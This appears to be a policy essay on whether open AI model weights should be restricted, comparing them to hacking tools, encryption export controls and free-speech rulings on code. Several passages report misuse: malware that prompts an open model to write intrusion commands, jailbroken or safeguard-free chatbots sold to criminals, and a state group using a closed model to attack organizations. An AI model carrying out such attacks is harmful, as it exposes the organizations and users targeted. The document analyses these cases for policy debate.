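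Litvak's map shows that attackers of every level used public tools, but not what those attackers would have done without them. He had no comparable data on the benefits and remained undecided, but he doubted the value of publishing complete remote-control packages that give an intruder everything needed for a break-in. He also found an advantage for defenders, who can search for the borrowed parts because compiled code is harder to disguise than text. By searching for one public library, Intezer found samples of tools from the North Korean group Lazarus that hardly any antivirus program had detected.

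In 2020 the security company Recorded Future found more than 10,000 servers of the kind attackers use to control infected computers, according to TechRadar's *Cybercriminals are turning security tools into a means of attack*. Metasploit ran on 1,122 of them, and Cobalt Strike, a commercial tool for penetration testers, ran on 1,441. Cobalt Strike's maker vets customers and does not publish the source code, but criminals used pirated copies. This supports CISA's remark that adversaries get hold of tools whether or not they are open source, though some of the servers may have belonged to legitimate testers.

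The strongest numbers against publication concern exploit code for particular flaws. Kenna Security's *Prioritization to Prediction*, from 2021, covers nearly 60,000 flaws published since 2017 and uses data from almost 500 organizations. Of these flaws, 6.5% had public exploit code, 3.7% had attacks recorded by sensors, and 1.3% had both. About 20% of the flaws with public exploit code therefore had recorded attacks, compared with under 3% of the rest. Among the attacked flaws, those with public code saw nearly 15 times as much activity, spread over six times as many organizations.

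Some of that difference probably arises because researchers are more likely to write exploits for popular software, which attackers would have chosen anyway. Kenna Security also compared flaws whose exploit code came out before the patch with flaws whose patch came first. When the code came first, attacks came an average of 98 days earlier, and companies took an average of 63 days to repair the flaws, ten days longer than for the others. This is a good argument for waiting to publish exploit code until a patch exists, but it applies less to general tools such as fuzzers, which do not come with a ready-made attack.

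CISA was probably right about how most security professionals behave. They publish and use the tools, and even Bejtlich did not expect them to stop. But the word "consensus" obscures a serious dispute, and the available counts mostly measure harm, because attacks leave traces and the break-ins that penetration tests prevent do not. An advocate of open weights can fairly cite the wide acceptance of Metasploit, but that acceptance does not prove that publishing it did more good than harm.

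### The Wassenaar controls on intrusion software

Governments had already tried to restrict some attack software. One reply to Thompson, *Misconceptions Regarding "Offensive Security Tools"* (2019), treated his proposal as a new version of earlier arguments over encryption, disclosure and the Wassenaar Arrangement. The Wassenaar Arrangement is a voluntary agreement among 42 countries (41 before India joined in 2017) on which weapons and dual-use technologies should need an export license. Each country writes its own rules to carry it out.

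After the Arab Spring, activists found that repressive governments had used Western surveillance software against dissidents. *Wassenaar Export Controls on Surveillance Tools* (Hinck, 2018) describes how Britain and France got controls related to "intrusion software" added to the Wassenaar export control list in 2013. The term meant software that avoids detection or defeats a computer's protections, and then either takes data or makes a program carry out someone else's instructions. The controls covered the "technology" for developing intrusion software and the products that create, deliver or operate it, but not the software itself. These products included the packages the Italian company Hacking Team sold to police forces.

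Penetration testers use products that work in much the same way, and researchers exchange "technology" whenever they explain how to exploit a flaw. Bratus, Capelis and colleagues (2014) warned of extensive harm to research in *Why Wassenaar Arrangement's Definitions of Intrusion Software and Controlled Items*, and proposed narrower wording that would still protect dissidents. The dispute grew in May 2015, when the Commerce Department published draft US rules that received almost 300 comments. Antivirus companies complained that the definition covered their own products, which also have to change how other programs run. Harley Geiger of Rapid7, which owns Metasploit, warned in SecurityWeek's *Cybersecurity Industry Remains Concerned Over Wassenaar Arrangement* that researchers might need licenses to share exploit code across borders.

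The fear had some basis. In 2015 HP withdrew its sponsorship of a phone-hacking contest in Tokyo because complying with the controls was legally difficult. Researchers at the contest show flaws that manufacturers then fix. Katie Moussouris, who advised the American negotiators, wrote in *Serious progress made on the Wassenaar Arrangement for global cybersecurity*, an article in The Hill, that paperwork could have delayed the response to an attack like the WannaCry worm by days or weeks.

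The Commerce Department dropped its draft, and the United States asked the other members to narrow the text. They refused in 2016 but agreed to three changes in December 2017. The controls on products now focused on software for the "command and control" of intrusion software. The members also exempted ordinary software updates and, most important for researchers, technology that people exchange to report a vulnerability to those who can fix it or to respond to an attack. Hinck doubted that the changes fully solved the problem, because the broad definition of intrusion software remained.

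The United States adopted the revised controls in *Information Security Controls* (2021), a rule in the Federal Register. Exporters may send the listed products to most countries without applying for a license. They still need a license for embargoed countries, for many foreign government customers, and whenever they have reason to know that someone will use the product on a computer without its owner's permission. The exemption for reporting vulnerabilities applies no matter who receives the information. This time the department received only 12 comments, according to Mayer Brown (2022), and the rule took effect in March 2022. The small number suggests that the changes had met most objections, though some companies may have grown tired of the subject.

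Advocates of open weights could use the 2015 draft as a warning. Officials wanted to stop a few surveillance companies, but they defined the software by what it did, and that definition also covered the work of many people who defend computers. The draft is a closer precedent for models that can hack than the 1990s encryption controls are, because the products it listed were themselves tools for attack.

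Governments eventually kept a narrower control that the industry could accept, and critics could cite it in reply. The 2021 US rule, however, requires an exporter to consider who the customer is and what the customer will do, and a developer who posts weights for anyone to download has no customer to check. The rule also does not cover published software, so it does not restrict the free version of Metasploit. The Wassenaar history therefore supports checking who gets access to a closed model more than it supports banning the publication of an open one.

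The dispute over tools for breaking into computers and the Wassenaar episode played little part in the debate over weights. CISA's post gave the first one paragraph and did not mention the second. Zuckerberg's essay and Mozilla's joint statement mention neither, perhaps because Linux is a more attractive comparison than an attack tool.

### What a model adds to a hacking tool

A vulnerability scanner compares the software on a machine with a list of known flaws. Metasploit can use some of those flaws, but its user has to choose the right exploit and know what to do after getting in. A capable model can read an unfamiliar program, look for a new flaw, write an exploit and try to correct it when it fails. Its user needs less skill, and patching known flaws gives less protection.

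A general-purpose model can also write the email that tricks an employee into opening a file, or sort through stolen documents. Some of its other uses have no parallel in penetration testing. A tester has to break into a network to show a company its weaknesses, but hardly anyone needs to make fake sexual images of a real person to protect that person. The history of hacking tools is therefore a poor argument for leaving that ability in a published model, and CISA itself advised filtering it out.

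Attackers have used open-weight models in real operations. In July 2025 Ukraine's computer emergency team, CERT-UA, described malware, LAMEHUG, that was emailed to government officials. The malware sent written instructions to Qwen2.5-Coder, an open-weight model from Alibaba, and the model turned them into Windows commands for collecting information about the computer and copying documents. CERT-UA linked the attack, with moderate confidence, to APT28, a group that Western governments connect to Russian military intelligence.

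LAMEHUG is weak evidence that open weights gave APT28 a new ability, since the group's programmers could have written those commands themselves. The malware also used a copy of the model hosted by Hugging Face, so the company could cut off access. However, commands that a model writes during an attack can differ each time, which makes it harder to search for fixed patterns as Litvak did. Defenders can still look for the written instructions and access keys inside the malware.

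Criminals also sell chatbots without safeguards. In June 2025 the security company Cato Networks examined two that used the name WormGPT. One ran on Mistral's open-weight Mixtral and the other on xAI's Grok through its API, so sellers were using both open and closed models. That August, the antivirus company ESET announced that it had discovered ransomware that used a small open-weight model from OpenAI to write its attack scripts. The ransomware was a prototype that researchers at New York University had built to show what such an attack could do.

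The best-documented large AI attack of 2025 used a closed model. In November, Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to attack about 30 organizations and had succeeded in a few cases. Anthropic noticed the activity on its own servers and banned the accounts. Nobody can observe the same activity on a criminal's own computer, so published cases probably understate misuse of open-weight models more than misuse of closed ones.

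Defenders' private use of published models is also hard to see. In April 2025 Cisco released Foundation-sec-8B, a version of Meta's Llama 3.1 further trained on security texts. Security teams can use it to summarize alerts and investigate incidents on their own machines, but its release does not show how many attacks it has helped stop. The largest recorded gains for defenders, such as Mozilla's repairs to Firefox, came from Anthropic's closed Mythos Preview.

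## What did the 1990s fight over encryption exports settle, and does it reach model weights?

In the 1990s the US government used export controls to try to keep strong encryption from spreading abroad, but it largely gave up. Unlike the later Wassenaar controls, these controls came up constantly in the debate over weights. Advocates of open weights concluded that controls on published models would fail too, would hurt the United States, and might violate the First Amendment's protection of free speech.

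### Export licenses, PGP and the Clipper chip

During the Cold War the State Department listed encryption as a munition. A company needed a license to sell an encryption program abroad, and officials later treated posting such a program on the internet as an export too. They readily approved only weak products, which from 1992 included software with 40-bit keys. A 40-bit key has about a trillion possible values, and each extra bit doubles that number. An attacker with no better method has to try them all. Netscape made two versions of its web browser, one with 128-bit keys for North America and one with 40-bit keys for everyone else. In 1995 Damien Doligez, a researcher in France, used his institute's idle computers to break a message encrypted by the weaker version in eight days.

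Phil Zimmermann, a programmer in Colorado, had released a much stronger program in 1991. Pretty Good Privacy, or PGP, let anyone encrypt email for free, and it soon spread abroad over the internet. Castro (2024), writing for the Center for Data Innovation, a Washington think tank, notes that its keys had at least 128 bits, far more than the rules allowed. Federal investigators spent about three years considering whether Zimmermann had illegally exported a munition, then dropped the case in January 1996 without charging him. By then MIT Press had published PGP's source code as a book. The government did not apply the export rules to books, so readers abroad could scan the pages and rebuild the program.

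In April 1993 the Clinton administration proposed a compromise in which people could use strong encryption but the government would hold a spare key. Its Clipper chip, meant for telephones, used a secret cipher from the National Security Agency (NSA). Every chip had its own key, and two government agencies would each store half of it. At the start of a call, the chip sent a block of data containing the key for that call, which police could unlock once they had both halves of the chip's key. The receiving chip would not work unless the block included a valid checksum, a short number calculated from the rest of the data.

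Matt Blaze, who later published the attack on master keys, was testing a pre-release device at AT&T's Bell Labs in 1994 when he noticed that the checksum had only 16 bits, which allows 65,536 values. Someone who kept trying random blocks would hit an acceptable one after about 42 minutes on average. The two devices would then communicate normally, but the police would find nothing useful in the block. The wait made the trick impractical for phone calls, though not for email. The flaw didn't break the cipher, but it defeated the one feature the government had designed the chip for. Few people bought Clipper phones, and the government abandoned the chip within a few years.

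### The retreat of 1996 to 2000

The government never suffered a final defeat in court. Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student in mathematics at Berkeley, wanted to publish the code for Snuffle, an encryption program he had written, and a paper about it. The State Department refused permission for both, according to *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (Rozenshtein, 2024). Bernstein sued with the help of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group. A district court held in 1996 that Snuffle's source code was speech. In 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, agreed two to one.

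The government asked for a rehearing before a larger group of judges. The Ninth Circuit agreed and withdrew the panel's opinion, which therefore has no legal force. Before those judges decided the case, the government loosened its export rules, and Bernstein was free to post his code.

The loosening had begun in November 1996, when President Clinton moved commercial encryption from the munitions list to the Commerce Department's list of goods with both civilian and military uses. Companies could export 56-bit products for two years if they promised to add a way for the government to recover keys. In July 1998 EFF showed how little protection 56-bit keys gave, with a machine that cost less than $250,000 to build and found one in under three days. Under rules from January 2000, companies could sell retail products of any strength to most countries after a single review, and programmers could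 post encryption source code if they told the government where it was.

Chilson and Whitehair (2024) wrote *Public Interest Comment* for the Abundance Institute, a nonprofit that promotes new technology. They credit this retreat to the lawsuits and to the strong encryption already available abroad. Researchers at George Washington University had counted 805 encryption products from 35 other countries by 1999. But American software companies had also lobbied hard, and Congress was considering bills to end the controls. The retreat is therefore weak evidence for any single argument against the controls.

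In December 2023 Alan Estevez, the Commerce Department under secretary responsible for export controls, said he had a team considering controls on AI models. In March 2024, 23 organizations and 24 academics replied with *Openness and Transparency in AI Provide Significant Benefits for Society* (2024), a letter to the commerce secretary led by CDT and Mozilla. The signatories warned that broad export controls on weights could have "significant negative consequences", might be impractical and "may unconstitutionally hinder scientific dialogue". These are separate claims, since a control could be constitutional but impractical, or effective but very harmful to the country that imposes it.

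### Would controls on weights be futile?

Of those who commented to NTIA, Castro used encryption most directly to argue that restricting open models would be futile. He said policymakers came to realize that limiting the lawful distribution of encryption had no effect on whether bad actors could get it. He thought policymakers faced a similar situation with AI models, and that the United States could do little to stop developers abroad from releasing open ones.

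But an encryption algorithm is a short piece of mathematics. In 1995 the British programmer Adam Back wrote a working version of RSA, an encryption method, in a few lines of code, which people wore on T-shirts to mock the export rules. Anyone who understood the published idea could write their own program. Someone who understands exactly how a language model works still has to pay to train one. Meta, which also told NTIA that the encryption controls had been a mistake, mentioned estimates that training a next-generation model would cost more than $1 billion within a few years.

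Chilson and Whitehair write approvingly that sharing weights "eliminates this cost barrier", the cost of training a model. This implies that when a developer withholds weights, anyone who cannot afford to train a comparable model still faces that barrier. A control on an unmatched model could therefore work until someone else matches it. Once the weights are public, they are as hard to recall as PGP was.

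By 2026 developers abroad were matching American models within months. Stout (2026), in *Open Models, Closed Minds*, discusses the worry in Washington over Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July. K3's successor was still ahead of the best American open-weight model in early December. People could therefore have gotten from Moonshot almost everything that a US ban on publishing weights would have withheld. Castro's prediction about foreign developers has come true, and Just Security, a law and policy site, similarly expects export controls on open models to be "porous and ineffective". A ban would matter more if an American company wanted to publish a model as capable as its best closed one. The ban might then give defenders several months, much like the head start Anthropic gave them with Mythos Preview.

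The encryption controls did have some effect. They did not keep PGP from people who went looking for it, but most people use whatever comes with their browser or phone, and for much of the 1990s browsers outside North America came with weak encryption. That was probably a large part of what the NSA wanted. Castro claims that limits on lawful distribution had no effect on bad actors, but this overlooks careless ones who used whatever encryption their browser came with.

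Some control over published encryption code also survived. From 2000, programmers who posted such code had to send the government a copy or its web address. In 2021 the Commerce Department dropped this requirement for code that uses standard methods but kept it for code that uses unusual methods. The requirement gave open source developers little trouble over two decades. A similar duty to notify the government before publishing a very capable model could give officials time to test the model and warn the people who need to prepare, though it would not stop anyone from misusing it.

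### Did the controls hurt the country that imposed them?

In a footnote, the joint letter calls export controls on browser encryption "a key inhibitor of international e-commerce". Meta calls the controls counterproductive and says the government itself came to prefer open source encryption, which turned out to be more secure. Castro says the controls kept American businesses from building strong encryption into their products and left American users with less protection.

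The commercial damage is hard to measure. In 1998 the Economic Strategy Institute, a Washington think tank, predicted that the controls would cost the US economy at least $35 billion over five years. The government lifted most of the controls before anyone could test that prediction, and American companies went on to dominate browsers and online shopping. They might have sold more without the controls, but they clearly kept their lead.

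There is better evidence for damage to security, but it came to light only in March 2015, when researchers announced an attack called FREAK. Many web servers still supported "export-grade" encryption, which programmers had added in the 1990s so that browsers sold abroad could connect. An attacker positioned between a browser and a server could alter the browser's opening message to request export-grade encryption. The server then replied with a 512-bit key, the longest the old rules had allowed for this purpose, and a bug made many browsers accept it even though they had requested a stronger one. The attacker could break that key in about seven hours with roughly $100 of rented computing power, and then read or change the traffic between browser and server.

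Two months later, another group announced Logjam, a similar attack on a different method of agreeing on a key. About 8% of the million most popular websites were vulnerable. With Logjam, an attacker could do most of the computation in advance, because many servers used the same large prime number. After about a week of computation on that prime, breaking an individual connection took about a minute.

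The sites vulnerable to FREAK included some belonging to the White House, the FBI and the NSA. Officials had meant to weaken foreigners' encryption, but the weak option ended up in software that Americans used too, and it stayed there for 15 years after the rules changed. FREAK is a more convincing example of self-inflicted harm than lost sales, and the joint letter could have cited it.

The argument against the 1990s export controls does not carry over neatly to model weights, because encryption mainly protects the person who uses it. Weakening encryption exposed ordinary users to attack, but forbidding a company to publish a model does not put a flaw in anyone's software. Such a ban could leave defenders without a useful tool, though it would also keep that tool from attackers.

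The commercial warning looks more relevant. Meta told NTIA that if the United States restricted open models, other countries would be eager to fill the gap. By 2026, Chinese developers were publishing most of the popular open-weight models, even though the United States had not restricted the publication of weights. American companies lost that part of the market mostly because they kept their best models closed, and they would presumably have done the same under a ban.

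### What officials predicted about encryption

Critics of the analogy tend to leave out how badly the officials' forecasts did. In 1997 the director of the FBI, Louis Freeh, warned Congress that unbreakable encryption would let drug lords, spies and terrorists communicate with impunity. The federal courts' annual wiretap reports, which began recording encryption in 2001, allow a rough check. No agency reported that encryption had kept it from reading what it intercepted until the report for 2012, which included four such cases.

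Mike McConnell ran the NSA when the government proposed the Clipper chip. In 2015 he and two other former senior officials wrote that the government's loss in that fight had not led to disaster, and that agencies had adapted and found other sources of information. By then, phones and online services recorded far more about people's movements and contacts than police could have collected in 1993.

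Freeh's forecast later became more accurate. Popular messaging apps made strong encryption the default in the 2010s, and in 2019 agencies reported more than 400 wiretaps they could not decipher. The reports leave out cases in which police did not seek a wiretap because they expected the messages to be encrypted. But officials had presented the danger as immediate, and it took well over a decade to show up in these figures.

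The 1990s fight over encryption exports is a good reason to ask officials for evidence when they predict that a publication will cause disaster, but a weaker reason to expect published models to be harmless. Encryption could hide a criminal's plan but did not help carry it out, while a capable model can find a flaw in a hospital's network and write the code to exploit it.

### Are model weights speech?

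American courts apply "strict scrutiny" to most laws that target what people express, and few laws survive it. They apply an easier test, "intermediate scrutiny", to laws that target what something does and restrict speech only incidentally. Courts are also very suspicious of prior restraints, which require a speaker to get permission before publishing. If weights are speech, requiring a license to export them would be a prior restraint.

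The joint letter cites two encryption cases to support the view that export controls on weights might be unconstitutional. One is the Ninth Circuit's opinion in Bernstein, which the court withdrew, as the letter's citation notes. The other is Junger v. Daley. Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs for his course on computers and the law. In 2000 the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. The court never decided whether the export controls were constitutional and sent the case back to the lower court to consider the new export rules, although CDT says in its own comments that the court "ruled against the government".

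A third case shows that readable code may get little protection. Eric Corley, who published a hacker magazine, posted a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs. In 2001 the Second Circuit agreed that the program was speech but upheld an order to take it down, because the law was aimed at what the program did.

The First Amendment argument for weights therefore has to go further than these cases. Chilson and Whitehair compare weights to object code, the ones and zeros that a computer runs. They quote the 1996 district court ruling in Bernstein, in which the judge compared object code to the roll of a player piano. The roll gives instructions to an instrument rather than a musician, but the music on it is still protected. On this view, weights communicate with a computer and are also speech.

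Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, rejects this based on the Ninth Circuit's reasoning. The court's opinion, which it later withdrew, covered only source code, and the judges expressly declined to rule on object code. They protected Snuffle because cryptographers read source code to understand each other's ideas, much as mathematicians read equations. Rozenshtein thinks the case shows only that code can be speech, and that a court must still ask whether the government is regulating what a particular piece of code expresses or what it does.

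Rozenshtein then argues that code deserves protection when people use it much as they use other forms of communication, so that its expressive role outweighs its functional one. It is not enough for code to convey information about itself, since everything does. He borrows an example from legal scholar Orin Kerr, who pointed out that the best way to explain a new padlock is to hand someone the lock. If that made the padlock speech, the First Amendment would cover every object and every action.

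Rozenshtein argues that weights fail this test because people distribute them so that computers can run them, and even an expert cannot tell what the numbers mean by looking at them. He distinguishes weights from raw scientific data, which is also unreadable but may be protected, because people mainly use weights to make a computer do something, not to describe the world. He allows that a ban could violate the rights of users who need the weights to run a model, or of someone who publishes weights as a protest. But most users reach models through a website and do not need the weights, and the government could still restrict such a protest for an important reason unrelated to its message.

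Rozenshtein goes slightly too far when he says that courts have avoided treating object code as speech. As CDT points out, the judges in Corley's case wrote that a novel in ones and zeros would have the same protection as one in English. CDT accepts that a court may care that weights are unreadable. But it suggests that weights may be more expressive than encryption code, because they reflect a vast amount of human writing and people can "read" them by running the model.

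Paradis (2024), in *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment*, develops this into a stronger reply. Paradis, a lawyer who also teaches at Columbia, argues that weights are data. The instructions are in the separate program that runs the model, and he agrees that governments can regulate those more freely. He argues that a language model's weights represent a collection of human speech that its developers chose and arranged. In Moody v. NetChoice, a 2024 case about social media, the Supreme Court said that compiling other people's speech is itself expressive, even when algorithms do the sorting. Paradis gives the example of two models, one trained only on Fox News transcripts and the other only on MSNBC's. They would answer very differently because of their makers' editorial choices.

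Paradis does not think it matters that the weights are unreadable. Nobody can read the raw data in a digital photograph either, but a law against certain photographs would still face strict scrutiny. He also notes that China vets its models' training data and answers to make sure they express approved ideas. An American law that did the same would plainly be censorship.

Paradis is persuasive about laws that target a model's opinions, but less so about a law that targets its ability to break into computers. Decoding a photograph gives back the picture someone took, while running a model produces text nobody had written or chosen. Paradis concedes that models transform their source material far more than ordinary compression does, but sees nothing in existing law that makes this important. Rozenshtein and two other law professors, Peter Salib and Doni Bloomfield, treat it as more important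 in Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem*. They defended a California bill that would have required developers of the largest models to guard against mass-casualty uses. In their view, such a law restricts weights because of what they do, and courts have upheld restrictions of that kind even on source code. They compare it to a ban on outdoor fires in a dry year, which is constitutional even though it stops protesters from burning effigies.

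### A ruling on gun files

The most important recent decision on code as speech is about 3D-printed guns. Defense Distributed, a Texas company, publishes computer files for making them. In 2018 New Jersey made it a crime to give such files to anyone who is not a licensed gun manufacturer, according to the Richmond Journal of Law and Technology's *Is Code Protected Speech?* (2026). The company sued, and lost in the Third Circuit in February 2026. The court acknowledged in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (Krause, 2026) that it was breaking new ground on the protection of computer code.

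The judges accepted that code can be speech but did not presume that it is. Everytown Law's *In Groundbreaking Decision, Third Circuit Finds No Constitutional Barrier to Regulating Distribution*, from a gun-control group that welcomed the result, explains that purely functional code gets no protection and that anyone claiming protection must show that the code is expressive. Defense Distributed had not provided enough facts to show this. Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) nevertheless argues that the ruling improved technology companies' chances, because it confirmed that some code qualifies for protection.

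A developer of open weights would find this test harder to meet than a programmer. A programmer can call other programmers to testify that they read source code to learn from it, but nobody could say that about a file of weights. The developer would have to rely on an argument like Paradis's about editorial choices in the training data. The ruling binds only federal courts in New Jersey, Pennsylvania, Delaware and the US Virgin Islands, and it may not last. In August 2026 Defense Distributed (2026) asked the Supreme Court to decide whether the First Amendment covers communicative code automatically or only when there are further signs that it is expressive. The company says appeals courts now disagree.

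No court has decided whether model weights are speech. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, still called the question unclear in October, but recommended that any licensing system include First Amendment protections. Under the protections CDT described in 2024, the government would set clear criteria, decide within a fixed time and allow a quick appeal to a judge. A licensing system with these protections would be more likely to survive a court challenge, and it would treat developers more fairly even if weights turned out not to be speech.

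### The export rule for closed weights

The Biden administration restricted exports of some model weights but exempted published ones. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) came out that January, in the administration's last week. It mainly covered advanced chips, but it also created a new control on the weights of certain closed models. According to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, companies would generally need a license to export the weights of a closed model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. King & Spalding's *Department of Commerce Issues Export Controls on Advanced Computing Chips* notes that the control left out all open-weight models and any closed model below that threshold. The threshold would rise as developers published more powerful models, since there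 is little point in restricting a closed model that is weaker than one anyone can download. Companies could also send controlled weights to customers based in 18 close allies without applying for a license.

A company needed a license to send its weights to a single customer in India or China, but because published weights were exempt, it could post them for the whole world without one. *The Open Weight Paradox*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that the government "tried to control AI weights" and then exempted most of them.

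But the exemption fits how American export law treats other publications. As an essay on the Harvard Law Review blog explains, the rules generally do not apply to widely disseminated software, an exception that reflects First Amendment values. In the 1990s officials refused to apply that exception to encryption, and Bernstein and Junger challenged the refusal in court. To control open weights, the Commerce Department would have to deny them the exception too, and would probably face similar lawsuits.

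The rule never took effect in practice. In May 2025, just before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule.

A year later the same administration used export law against two closed models. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a license before giving any foreigner access to its Mythos and Fable models, including foreign employees working in the United States. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an American company had reportedly told officials that researchers could bypass the models' safeguards and use their full hacking abilities. Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it switched the models off for everyone.

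The order went further than the encryption controls in one respect, because it applied even though Anthropic had not sent the weights to anyone. Since 2009, the department had advised companies that letting foreigners use software over the internet was not an export. EFF revived its 1990s argument that code is speech and complained that other models with similar abilities faced no such control. It also cited an open letter in which security experts warned that the order kept defenders from using the best tools to find and fix flaws. In 2024, advocates of open weights could cite no case of self-inflicted harm as clear as this one, though it came from a control on closed models.

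*US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reported that the department exempted some trusted organizations from the license for Mythos on June 26 and lifted the controls entirely on June 30. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said his department had reassessed the risk of the models reaching the wrong people, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. The order had at least been easy to enforce, because Anthropic could shut down its models, which Zimmermann could never have done with PGP.

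That November, the department formally repealed the 2025 rule in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). The same document restricts exports of advanced chips to overseas data centers that rent large amounts of computing power to companies based in China and certain other countries. The restriction is meant to keep those companies from training the most advanced models. Khawam had argued in September, in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026), that export controls can still work after weights are public, but only at the right chokepoints. Chips are a plausible chokepoint because few companies can make them and nobody can copy them over the internet. Officials in the 1990s could not have controlled PGP by restricting hardware, because it ran on an ordinary home computer.

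## How did marginal-risk analyses use the record of software security?

In February 2024, Kapoor and colleagues applied a method that security engineers use to decide which threats matter, and judged what a published model adds by comparing it with the tools hackers already had. Most other people who brought software's history into the debate over weights used it as an analogy, arguing that openness should work for Llama because it had worked for Linux.

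Marginal risk is the risk that publishing weights adds to what existing technology, including closed models, already makes possible. A downloadable chatbot may give accurate information about a dangerous virus, for example, but much of that information is also on the internet. The chatbot will seem far more alarming if all of that information is counted rather than only what it adds. Two studies found that language models gave people no significant advantage over the internet in finding what they would need for a biological attack.

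That May, Basdevant and colleagues restated the idea, and NTIA adopted it in July. Kapoor's 24 co-authors included people from Meta, Hugging Face and Mozilla's AI company, which all had a stake in open models, though the co-authors wrote for themselves, not their employers.

### Six steps from threat modeling

Security engineers use threat modeling before they decide how to protect a system. They list who might attack it, by what route, and with how much skill and money, then check which of those attacks the existing protections would stop. This keeps a small company from preparing for a foreign spy agency when its most likely attacker is an amateur.

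Kapoor and colleagues turned the practice into six steps for analyzing a published model. Spear phishing shows how the steps work. In this kind of attack, criminals send an email tailored to one person to trick them into giving up a password or money.

1. Identify the threat. The analyst says who would misuse the model and how, for instance a small gang that has a model write its emails.
2. Describe the existing risk without open models. Gangs already write such emails by hand.
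3. Describe the existing defenses. Email services and operating systems filter out many suspicious messages.
4. Look for evidence of marginal risk. A filter may stop a message whether a person or a model wrote it, so the analyst needs to show that the model gets more messages through or makes the fraud much cheaper.
5. Ask how easily people could defend against the added risk, including with AI.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions, such as how quickly models will improve.

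The fifth step largely overlaps with Shevlane and Dafoe's questions about who can use a publication for defense. The fourth step is the hardest because it requires evidence about a comparison, so showing that a model can write a convincing email is not enough.

### Grades for seven studies

Kapoor and colleagues then graded seven earlier studies, each on a different kind of misuse: spear phishing, hacking, disinformation, biological weapons, voice-cloning scams, fake sexual images of real people, and child sexual abuse material. They judged six of the analyses incomplete. The phishing study, for example, clearly described low-skilled criminals who have a model write their emails, but it did not examine whether those emails would get past the protections in ordinary email services.

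For hacking, *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* assessed the 2023 paper by Seger and colleagues and rated it poorly. The 2023 paper described the threat very broadly, as the creation of malware, without saying who would create it. It did not discuss how common malware attacks already were. It mentioned some defenses, such as bug bounties, but not how well they worked, and it did not consider using language models for defense. It also gave no evidence that open models had contributed to any attack, and it did not compare them with what a criminal could learn from the internet or from a jailbroken closed model.

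These criticisms are accurate, but malware was only one of many subjects in that paper. Kapoor and colleagues also chose studies that discussed both openness and a type of misuse, whether or not the studies were meant to compare open models with anything else. Some of the seven therefore failed to meet criteria that they were not written to address.

Kapoor and colleagues wrote that an incomplete assessment was not necessarily flawed, but was insufficient on its own to show that open models increased the risk to society. The count of six out of seven is good evidence that hardly anyone had measured marginal risk by early 2024, but not that the risk was low.

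### Finding software flaws with a model in 2024

Kapoor and colleagues worked through two cases to show what a fuller analysis would look like. One was automated vulnerability detection, in which an attacker uses a model to search software for flaws. The attacker could be a lone hacker, a small group or a government.

Marginal-risk analyses used the record of software security to describe the existing risk. Attackers had long used fuzzers to find flaws, and Metasploit was free to download. Attackers also already had the advantage Anderson described, since they need only one working flaw.

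Defenders could respond to this too by running the same tools on their own software first, paying outsiders to report flaws, and building systems in layers so that one flaw does not expose everything.

Kapoor and colleagues knew of no evidence that criminals had successfully used an open model to find vulnerabilities. People were advertising such tools on the dark web, but it was unclear whether the tools ran on open models. Closed models were not obviously safer, since honest programmers also look for flaws. To illustrate this, the researchers gave ChatGPT and Llama 2 the same code, which contained a recently reported flaw. Both models detected that the program copied data without checking that it would fit. OpenAI could see such a request on its servers but could not easily tell whether it came from an attacker or from someone trying to fix the program.

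Kapoor and colleagues concluded that the marginal risk was low, and they expected defenders to benefit from language models at least as much as attackers. Researchers had already used language models to help Google's free fuzzing service test more of each program, and defenders can monitor their own systems far more closely than outsiders can.

The conclusion rested on three stated assumptions: defenders would continue to have better access than attackers to the best tools for finding flaws, defenders would invest in using those tools, and the balance between attack and defense would not change dramatically as models improved.

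Fuzzers and Metasploit were a reasonable baseline at the time. Neither can discover a new flaw and write an exploit for it, but the open models of early 2024 could not do this reliably either. Kapoor and colleagues also kept the case narrow and said that creating malware would need its own analysis.

### Fake sexual images

Kapoor and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion in their other case, fake sexual images. People had made such images with Photoshop for years, and one bot on the messaging service Telegram, which used older AI methods, had produced more than 100,000 sexualized images of women. Kapoor and colleagues still found that open models posed a considerable marginal risk.

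A user can fine-tune an open image generator on photographs of one person and share the result, which lets people with no skill make images of that person. The developer of a closed generator can block such requests, but users of an open one easily get around its safeguards. Several cases with identifiable victims had already occurred.

Defense is also harder than for software flaws, because the target cannot install a patch. Some of the models run on a phone or a laptop, so Kapoor and colleagues thought it was too late to stop them from spreading. They recommended acting against the images and the versions people had tailored to make them, although both can circulate through anonymous or encrypted channels.

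The method therefore does not always support openness, and the existence of an older tool is not enough to decide a case. Photoshop, for example, was a weak precedent because each image took time and skill to make.

### Disputes over the comparison

A critic can object that the choice of baseline often determines the answer. A model that explains the flaws it finds adds a good deal to what a fuzzer offers, but nothing to what an equally good public model offers. Kapoor and colleagues allow several baselines, including hypothetical ones such as releasing the same model only through an API, and they warn against assuming that closed models are safe. Their approach is sensible as long as analysts say which baseline they are using. But a jailbroken closed model is not equivalent to a downloaded one, because its developer can repair the safeguard or close the user's account.

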